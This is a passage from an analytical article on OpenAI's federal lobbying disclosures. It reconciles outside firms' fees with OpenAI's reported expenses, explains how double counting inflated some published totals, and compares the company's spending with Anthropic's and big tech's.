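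| **All five** | | **$2,050,000** | | **$330,000** |

Miller Strategies earned the most, although it started about a year after Akin Gump and DLA Piper. Its quarterly fee in early 2026 was almost twice Akin Gump's. The higher fee could reflect more work or better access, but lobbying disclosure forms don't record hours, so we can't tell which from the filings.

Sources disagree on Akin Gump's total. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on an anonymous research website, puts it at $670,000. Ithildin also gives the firm's usual fee as $80,000 a quarter, which comes to $640,000 for 2024 and 2025. The other $30,000 is probably the firm's income for its first, partial quarter in 2023. It started on 21 November, so a proportional fee for the rest of that year would have been about $36,000. Legis1's tally of $590,000, which seems to run to September 2025, equals $30,000 plus seven quarters at $80,000. The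 Revolving Door Project therefore seems to have missed one report, and the five firms probably earned $2.08 million.

LegiList shows five quarterly reports from Miller Strategies for the period, and Ithildin gives a range of $80,000 to $150,000 for the quarterly fee. Since the total was $680,000, the firm must have received $80,000 in one quarter and $150,000 in each of the other four. The $80,000 quarter was almost certainly the last of 2024, because the firm's registration took effect partway through it.

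The totals aren't enough to do the same calculation for DLA Piper or Mercury. DLA Piper earned $50,000 to $90,000 a quarter, according to Ithildin. Hogan Lovells' registration took effect in January 2024, so it could not have earned its $20,000 before then.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's quarterly expenses come from Ithildin. The Akin Gump and Miller Strategies columns are the estimates worked out above.

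| Quarter | OpenAI's reported expenses | Akin Gump (estimate) | Miller Strategies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2023 | $260,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $340,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | $480,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | $430,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $510,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $560,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $620,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
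| Jul–Sep 2025 | $920,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $890,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,010,000** | **$670,000** | **$680,000** |

An anonymous site is a weak source, but other sources confirm much of the expenses column. OpenAI's own report gives $890,000 for the fourth quarter of 2025, Legis1 gives $920,000 for the third, and Axios gives $560,000 for the first. The nine quarters also add up to $5.01 million, the same total the Revolving Door Project gives. OpenAI amended its reports for the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and Ithildin marks its figures for those quarters as amended.

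OpenAI reported lobbying spending of $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025. The 2023 figure covers only one quarter, so the annual totals overstate the growth in 2024. The quarterly average rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $440,000 in 2024 and about $750,000 in 2025.

OpenAI's lobbying spending grew by $1.23 million between 2024 and 2025. About $520,000 of the increase came from Miller Strategies' first full year and another $120,000 from Mercury, so the two newest firms account for roughly half of it. Most of the $300,000 jump in the third quarter of 2025 probably came from OpenAI's own staff or from other costs, such as trade association dues, because Miller Strategies' and Akin Gump's fees were flat by then and the other two firms' fees were small.

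### Why the fees and expenses overlap

An organisation with its own lobbyists has to report everything it spends on lobbying. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate interpret this as "including all payments to retained lobby firms or outside entities", whether or not those firms also have to register. They add that the organisation's reported expenses should therefore be greater than its outside firms' reported fees. *Compliance Webinar* (2019), the law firm Skadden's training slides for companies that lobby, gives the same instruction.

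If OpenAI pays Miller Strategies $150,000 for a quarter, that money appears in the public record twice, once as the firm's income and once within OpenAI's expenses. Adding the two columns counts it twice. The correct calculation subtracts the fees:

- OpenAI's reported expenses, October 2023 to December 2025: $5.01 million
- Fees reported by the five firms: $2.05 million
- Everything else: $2.96 million

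The firms' share is about 41 percent ($2.05 million of $5.01 million). Including Akin Gump's missing $30,000 would raise it by about half a percentage point.

The remaining $2.96 million covers more than OpenAI's in-house team. Besides the team's pay and overhead, it includes travel, a share of the pay of anyone else who helped with lobbying, and payments to outside companies that didn't have to register. It should also include the part of OpenAI's trade association dues that goes to lobbying. OpenAI belongs to at least two such groups, BSA and TechNet.

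### How reliable is the 41 percent?

Rounding has little effect on the share. Each figure can be off by up to $5,000, and the total for the firms comes from about 27 reports. In the worst case, the share could be as low as 38 percent or as high as 44 percent, but most of the errors should cancel out. Some filers also round incorrectly. Skadden cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office audit that found 20 percent of reports did not round properly to the nearest $10,000.

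Timing should matter even less over nine quarters. A late payment doesn't move income or expenses from one quarter to another. But an organisation reports dues in the quarter when it pays them, so one large annual payment could make that quarter's spending look unusually high.

**The accounting method** is a bigger uncertainty. The published tallies don't show whether OpenAI used the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions (Method A) or those in the tax code (Method C). If it used Method C, the $5.01 million would include any state lobbying and public campaigns, and the firms' share of the federal part would be higher than 41 percent. A company that chooses the tax code's definitions must use them for the whole calendar year, so a change of method can't explain the jump in mid-2025.

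DLA Piper's total is also uncertain. Legis1 gives the firm $600,000 in a tally that seems to end in September 2025, but the Revolving Door Project and Ithildin both give $590,000 through December. The two figures can't both be right, because a running total doesn't fall unless the firm amends a report. Legis1 may have counted both an original report and its amendment. If Legis1 is correct and DLA Piper earned another $50,000 in the last quarter, the five firms' share would be about 43 percent.

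The calculation also depends on whether OpenAI followed the rule and included the firms' fees in its reported expenses. Those expenses exceeded the firms' combined fees in every quarter, but that could be true even if OpenAI had left the fees out. The best evidence that it included them comes from late 2023, when it reported $260,000 for the quarter and Chan Park was its only registered lobbyist. That is a lot for one lobbyist, and it is easier to explain if it includes the $80,000 to $120,000 that Akin Gump and DLA Piper probably earned that quarter, though Altman's time and other costs could also have raised it. If OpenAI left out the fees, its real total would be about $7.06 million and the firms' share would be 29 percent.

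### Why do published totals disagree?

Several published totals for OpenAI are well above what the company reported. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* said OpenAI had spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives "more than $1.7 million" for the same half-year. Double counting could explain both, as well as the totals from Legis1 and Ithildin:

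| Published total | OpenAI's reported expenses | Fees that would explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times*, 2023: $380,000 | $260,000 | Akin Gump $30,000, DLA Piper $90,000 |
| *Financial Times*, first half of 2025: $1.8 million | $1.18 million | Miller Strategies $300,000, Akin Gump $160,000, DLA Piper $100,000–$180,000, plus Mercury |
| Brennan Center, first half of 2025: over $1.7 million | $1.18 million | The same four firms |
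| Legis1, to September 2025: $5.33 million | $4.12 million | DLA Piper $600,000, Akin Gump $590,000, Hogan Lovells $20,000 |
| Ithildin, to December 2025: $6.95 million | $5.01 million | Miller Strategies $680,000, Akin Gump $670,000, DLA Piper $590,000 |

Ithildin's case is certain because the site shows how it added the figures, and Legis1's is nearly certain because the numbers match to the dollar. Legis1 also seems to have left out Miller Strategies and Mercury, probably because those firms spelled OpenAI's name differently.

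The explanation for the *Financial Times* figures is likely but unproven. It fits the 2023 figure only if DLA Piper earned $90,000 in its first quarter, the top of Ithildin's range. For the first half of 2025, adding the three older firms' fees gives $1.74 million to $1.82 million, before counting any income for Mercury. OpenAI's amendment of its first-quarter report is a less likely explanation, because the original figure would have had to be about $1.18 million, roughly double the amended one.

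The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lobbying spending "more than quadrupled". Its figures include some double counting, but OpenAI's own figures also more than quadrupled, from $260,000 to $1.18 million. Both comparisons are between a three-month period and a six-month one, and average spending per quarter grew about 2.3 times.

The Brennan Center's comparison is more misleading. Its figure for 2024, $1.8 million, matches OpenAI's reported expenses, but its figure for early 2025 seems to count the firms' fees twice. OpenAI reported spending about two-thirds as much in the first six months of 2025 as in all of 2024, but the Brennan Center's figures make the two amounts look almost equal. The Brennan Center was still right that 2025 was on track to be a record.

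### How OpenAI compares with other companies

OpenAI spends much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025 and Microsoft spent $10.1 million, according to Raw Story. OpenAI's $2.99 million was less than a fifth of Alphabet's total. Alphabet ranked second among the large technology companies that year, probably behind Meta. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Meta spent $7.1 million, more than OpenAI had reported since it first registered.

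OpenAI's lobbying spending was much closer to Anthropic's. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000. By the last quarter, Anthropic was spending more, at $1.1 million to OpenAI's $890,000. The $1.1 million figure is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which describes it as monthly spending, apparently by mistake. Anthropic seems to have spent about $3.1 million in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI, based on a figure in Quartz (2026).

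Both companies spent more in 2026:

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending totaled about $2.2 million in the first half of 2026, almost double the $1.18 million it reported for the first half of 2025. Third-quarter reports were due on 20 October but are not included here.

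The growth in OpenAI's lobbying spending in early 2026 seems to have come from staff, dues and other costs rather than outside firms. Four of the firms earned a combined $330,000 in the first quarter, about the same as the firms' quarterly average in 2025. Their share of OpenAI's lobbying expenses fell to 32 percent, while the amount left for other costs rose to $690,000.

### Spending outside these reports

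Some of OpenAI's largest lobbying contracts may be in the states. The Revolving Door Project puts OpenAI's lobbying spending in Texas at between about $899,000 and $1.69 million for 2025 and 2026. The figure is a range because Texas reports lobbyists' pay in bands. OpenAI also paid a California firm $107,750 in 2024 and $151,250 in 2025, and a New York firm $137,500 in 2025. If OpenAI used Method C, some of these state costs would also be in its federal reports. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that OpenAI's Irish company has been in Germany's lobbying register since April 2024.

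Election spending is also separate from lobbying. OpenAI founded and funded a political committee to support a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The couple gave their own money, and the amount was about five times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. Other industry investors and executives have backed Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns.
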